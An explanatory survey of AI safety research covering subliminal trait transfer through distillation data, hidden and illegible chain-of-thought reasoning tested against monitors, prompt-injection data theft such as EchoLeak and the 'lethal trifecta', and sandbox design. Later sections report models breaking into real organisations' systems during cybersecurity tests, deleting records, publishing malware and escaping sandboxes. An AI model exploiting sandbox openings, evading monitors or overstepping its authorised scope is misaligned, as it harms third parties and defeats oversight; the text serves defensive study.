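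In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed how simple the pattern can be. They counted how often a biased teacher started its replies with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or its neighbours. In the small Pythia models they tested, these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. The teacher's preference had made some numbers slightly more common, and learning to reproduce those frequencies was enough to shift the student's preference too. In OLMo models, the artificial sequences preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier work with related methods had found that most of the effect disappeared. Frequencies therefore explain only part of the transfer, and how much they explain depends on the model.

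Gisler and colleagues tried a much stricter filter on ordinary prose. Their teacher models paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one on how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words connected to the animal. Another model checked samples of the remaining paraphrases and rejected about 2%.

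Students still picked up the teacher's preference. Those trained by a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and the difference for eagles was 11.1 points. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls. Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers negative sentences about the animal, such as one saying that dolphins look bloated. Students trained on faithful paraphrases of these sentences still came to prefer the animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

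Gisler and colleagues cannot entirely rule out subtle differences in meaning, because no humans checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to clean training data with a paraphraser, because the paraphraser in this experiment was the source of the trait. A low capacity for hidden information doesn't help much either. Picking one animal out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, and a megabyte of text can carry about 3,000 bits at the rate of 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured.

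Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This may work where inspecting the data does not, but it detects only traits that someone thinks to test for.

### When the two models start out different

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when teacher and student had independent starting points, and they proposed a theory to explain why. A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. If two models start with the same parameters, then under suitable conditions each step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also moves its parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's. The student therefore becomes more like the teacher, even in ways unrelated to the training data. Models with different starting parameters lack this alignment.

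If a shared start were necessary, developers could block the channel by taking training data only from unrelated models. Some later evidence suggests that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports six tests between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, covering three animals in each direction. The preference fell in four of the tests, and the largest increase was 1.3 points.

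Tang and colleagues searched harder and did find transfer. They trained students under many settings and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
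| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All but the last row compare Pythia models with one another. When both the starting parameters and the order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The effect can therefore occur without shared starting parameters, but it is then usually tiny. The largest increase for such a pair was 61.1 points, so a developer can't assume the effect will always be tiny. The models were very small by current standards, with 160 million parameters in most of the tests.

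Stronger transfer between unrelated models has occurred when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In an experiment called *phantom transfer*, teachers with a preference for, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and a model that knew the preference removed even subtle signs of it from the answers. Feng and colleagues report that people and other models could often still identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. Some of the transfer probably occurred because the filter missed meaningful references to the preference, and a better filter might reduce it.

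### How the training method changes the result

Subliminal learning can look robust or fragile depending on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* is the number of independent directions of change it allows. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

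How often students showed the teacher's trait also depended heavily on the instructions at the top of the context window. In one case, students were trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When asked about favourite animals under the same instruction, they mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers. They did so in 13.0% of answers with no instruction, close to the untrained model's 8.9%, and in 0.9% under Qwen's default instruction. A developer who tested such a model without the training instruction could easily miss the preference.

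Feng and colleagues corrected the claim about rank. The best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. The effect is not limited to LoRA, however, because full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait given far more data, and Tang and colleagues saw the same in a Pythia model.

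The correction makes the problem look worse, because normal training choices increased the transfer. Adding more varied examples increased it, and so did penalties that keep a student's parameters close to their starting values, though one might expect such penalties to prevent odd side effects.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes transfer in eight more kinds of training task, where it was again uneven. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance.

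All of these experiments changed the student by training it. The danger arises when a developer uses one model's output to train another, which is now common. The experiments do not show that a model picks up a trait from such text when it only reads it in its context window, which is how the components of an email assistant receive text.

### What developers reported in 2026

Roger's experiment used only one early version of a 2025 model. For newer models, the main public evidence is in *system cards*, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a model when they release it.

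Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The reasoning is often full of jargon or written like a telegram, and in rare cases whole passages are almost illegible. The worst examples came from a card puzzle during training. The model began in ordinary language, but in most long attempts it drifted into invented terms, strings of symbols and emojis. In the training tasks where this happened, it typically returned to a more normal style just before using a tool or answering a person.

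Illegible text differs from encoded reasoning in that an overseer can see that they do not understand it. Paraphrasing would not help much, since a paraphraser has to understand a passage to preserve its meaning. Anthropic's review of the training transcripts found little sign of deception and no clear evidence of unexpected goals, but such a review is less reassuring about passages that nobody can read.

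OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a more direct test for hidden reasoning. The model had to complete a programming job while also solving a secret mathematics problem, and conceal the numerical answer in its code without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that it could not solve them without written reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task.

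OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises this as no evidence of steganographic reasoning, and infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is a sensible reading, but the monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics. An overseer in ordinary use would not know what kind of hidden work to expect, and reasoning towards a harmful goal might be much harder to distinguish from the legitimate task than mathematics is from programming.

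The limit may also be changing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that Astra can solve competition problems at a level of 30.9 minutes without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A search for hidden writing can reveal less about a model that can do more without writing anything down.

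Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less useful to monitors overall, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes absent. The institute could generally understand the reasoning but found more unclear phrases. It tested only single exchanges, and had preliminary evidence that the text becomes less legible later in a long task.

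These results cover only the models and tasks tested, and further training could change them. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (NeurIPS 2025) found that penalising certain wording in a chain of thought can teach a model to disguise its reasoning while still solving the task in the same way. A developer who trains a model to avoid alarming language would therefore need to repeat the tests afterwards.

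## Sandboxed tool use: isolation that depends on its configuration

A model that can run commands on a computer can leak information by copying a file and sending it somewhere, which is easier than hiding the information in the wording of a text. Developers therefore often run such agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Unlike FLOWSH, the command-line system described earlier, which labels data and follows it through each command, an ordinary sandbox puts one boundary around everything the agent does. The operating system or other ordinary software enforces that boundary whatever the model outputs, so the guarantee is strong if the boundary is set up correctly.

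### What a sandbox restricts

| What the sandbox limits | Example for a coding agent | What could happen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent can change only the files in one project folder | It could alter system files or collect private documents |
| Programs | Every program the agent starts runs under the same limits | A script could do things that the agent itself may not |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | The real keys stay outside the sandbox | The agent could act on other systems in the user's name |
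| Network addresses | The agent can contact only approved sites | It could send data to an attacker or download malicious software |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced a sandbox for the company's coding agent in 2025, argues that sandboxing needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection could send out any sensitive file it can read. Without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access, because the programs and settings that restrict it are themselves files.

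### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker could use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Dongol's Leaky Summariser meets all three conditions because it looks up an account number, reads a stranger's email, and can fetch web pages.

Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Limiting file access and keeping credentials outside the sandbox both reduce the private data the agent can reach. Network limits close the routes by which data could leave. They also keep out some untrusted content, because the agent can no longer open arbitrary web pages, but hostile text can still arrive in a file that the user puts in the project folder. A sandbox therefore does least about untrusted content, which the dual-LLM pattern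 and FIDES were designed to handle.

The test covers only theft. An agent with no network access can still follow an injected instruction to delete the user's work. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, treats such unintended actions as a separate kind of harm, and they depend on what each application can do.

A single tool can supply the whole trifecta. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that let models read reports posted by strangers, open the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where those strangers could see them. An email tool comes close, because anyone can send the assistant a message.

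Willison lists 14 products in which researchers demonstrated this sort of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took out. These fixes do not protect people who combine tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier controls the combination. Willison also distrusts products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

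### How Claude Code's sandbox works

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. The sandbox reduces these requests by letting the agent work freely within fixed limits.

Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the current project folder. They can reach the internet only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved sites and asks the user about any new one. The operating system enforces both limits on commands and on any script or program they start. Users can allow or forbid particular folders and sites. The agent may be able to read files it can't change, so a developer who keeps keys in another folder needs to check that the agent can't read them.

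Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This figure measures convenience, but not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether users judged the remaining requests more carefully.

A prompt injection that succeeds inside the sandbox can still harm the user outside it. The compromised agent can alter code in the project folder, and if a developer later runs that code outside the sandbox, the attacker's changes run there too. Anthropic also claims that the sandbox completely contains any successful injection and so keeps the user secure, which overstates the protection.

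The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers has stronger protection for credentials. Programmers use a system called git to save code to a site such as GitHub, which requires a key that never enters the sandbox. The agent instead has a substitute key that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is saving to the branch the user chose, then adds the real key and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the agent could still misuse the one operation the proxy permits, but could not take the real key and use it elsewhere. Similarly, the dual-LLM planner refers to an email by a variable name without holding its contents.

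Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, describes a setting for organisations that require sandboxing, which makes Claude Code stop if the sandbox is unavailable. The setting is optional, so an organisation that forgets to turn it on may have less protection than it thinks. FIDES carries a similar risk because it treats unlabelled tools as trusted.

### EchoLeak and permitted exits

A network limit's effectiveness depends on its list of approved sites. According to Claude Almanac, the default list for the server version includes GitHub, which a coding agent needs to fetch code. But anyone can publish on GitHub, and Microsoft gives the example of an application that could leak sensitive data because it can write to public repositories there. This is a good reason for the git proxy to check the destination of each request as well as the site.

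Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with people's emails and documents, had a flaw known as EchoLeak that let private data leave through a permitted path. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that an attacker's text could cause the assistant to put the data into an ordinary link. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time the details became public in June.

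Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, according to the official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The score reflects Microsoft's judgment that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2025. The attacker didn't have to break through a boundary, because producing links was part of the assistant's job.

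Microsoft uses ordinary code to block reported data leaks. After a researcher showed that a Copilot product could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route, looked for variants, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Such a block works however an attacker words the prompt injection, but it covers only routes that somebody has identified. Microsoft acknowledges that an injection might also leak data through an implicit flow, such as whether the assistant calls a certain tool.

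### Tests that were connected to the internet

In the most serious recent failures, the boundary was missing, so the models did not have to find a way through it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected.

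Neither company knew about the connection until the search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The first search had missed it because that search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and the company had not realized that the runs involved also had access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

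| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic had not yet examined this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
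| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly maintained that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's application | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, then realised it was not and stopped |

All the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

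### What Anthropic concluded about the models

At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been told to attack, and they arguably had reason to believe that nothing they attacked was real. In September, Anthropic took a harsher view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributing the models' conduct to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

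The change of view came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model in the middle of an incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, although the model mentioned possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

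In another experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 each saw a single tool result from the incident, without the earlier context. They were much more likely than the original to recognise signs that the system was real. The copies had no half-finished task to justify. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar benefit when they hid a user's suggested answer from workers.

A monitor can also fail because it reads too much. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. FLOWSEAL, which checks outgoing messages for private data, avoids a similar danger by hiding the conversation from its checking model. The safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests would have blocked all three main incidents.

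Anthropic found no sign that the models had concealed their actions, cooperated with one another or pursued goals of their own. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both conclusions can be right, because the open connection made the harm possible but the models' conduct still determined whether it happened.

### When the setup was as intended

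A correctly configured sandbox can still have software flaws. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and had then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

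In other cases, the testers have left the boundary open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was the institute's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The sandbox was working as designed, so checking its configuration would not have revealed a mistake. The testers had no enforced limit on which systems the model could reach online. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

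### Rates from a deliberately weakened sandbox

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's November 2026 report on how often its models took advantage of a sandbox that testers had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is negligible, and it would take roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish rates that close with the usual 95% confidence.

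These figures measure the models' conduct, not the strength of the sandbox, because the testers left an opening on purpose. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reflects this by describing a lower tendency to escape. In a sound sandbox with no opening, all three models would score zero, however strong that tendency was.

The risk in each run is the chance that the sandbox has an opening multiplied by the chance that the model uses it. Suppose one run in 1,000 has an opening by mistake, and models behave as they did in the test. In a million runs, a model like Mythos 5 would use about 390 of the 1,000 openings, and one like Mythos 5.2 would use about 31. Better conduct therefore reduces the damage from mistakes, but a rate of 3.1% still matters for an agent that people run constantly. If the same opening were present in 100 independent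 runs, the chance that Mythos 5.2 would use it at least once would be about 96%. Real mistakes tend to repeat because developers often copy one configuration many times. An attacker's instructions could also make a model use an opening that it would otherwise leave alone.

The test rates may not carry over to real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, in which case 3.1% is too low. But in the July incidents, models justified attacks partly by believing that nothing was real, so suspicion could also make a test rate too high.

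Anthropic had the same difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so a tester can't easily tell whether they would have stopped on the real internet. A network block avoids this problem because it works the same way whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

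### What can be checked before a run

A tester can check much of a sandbox before running a model in it. Anthropic's July report says that careful validation of every path to the internet would have helped to reveal the open connection sooner. The most direct check is to try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox, since the written description of the setup may be wrong, as it was here. This can easily find an open connection, but it covers only the paths the tester thinks to try, so it is unlikely to find the kind of unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

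Some checks concern the model's instructions. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the company thinks that stating this clearly would probably have kept the models off the internet. The false statement that there was no internet access also did harm, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. But even an accurate prompt works only if the model follows it, so it can only supplement the network limit.

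Anthropic also recommends watching test logs in real time and reviewing network records, in case the earlier checks missed something. These measures matter more for a sandbox than for a proof such as Dongol's, which assumes that the monitor handles every tool call. The people running a sandbox have to keep that true each time somebody changes the setup. When two organisations share this work, each may think the other has done it.

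### Working without a network

Blocking all network access is the easiest restriction to check, but it makes an agent much less useful. A coding agent often needs to download software libraries, read current documentation and save its work to a shared repository. According to Claude Almanac, the server version of Claude Code offers three levels of access: none, approved sites only (the default), and the whole internet. Allowing only approved sites keeps most routine programming possible, but somebody has to assess whether information could leave through those sites, and an agent researching an unfamiliar problem may need sites that nobody thought to approve.

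Removing any part of the trifecta would make an email assistant almost useless, because its job is to read private messages, including those from strangers, and send replies. As a compromise, Microsoft lets Copilot draft messages in Outlook but requires the user to approve and send them. This is somewhat less convenient, and it works only if the user reads the draft.

Cutting off internet access makes a cybersecurity exercise less realistic for safety testers, and a model that performs poorly in a closed simulation may be more capable outside it. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk of internet access. A closed test also tends to look artificial, so the model may be more likely to treat it as a test, and its behaviour may be less informative.
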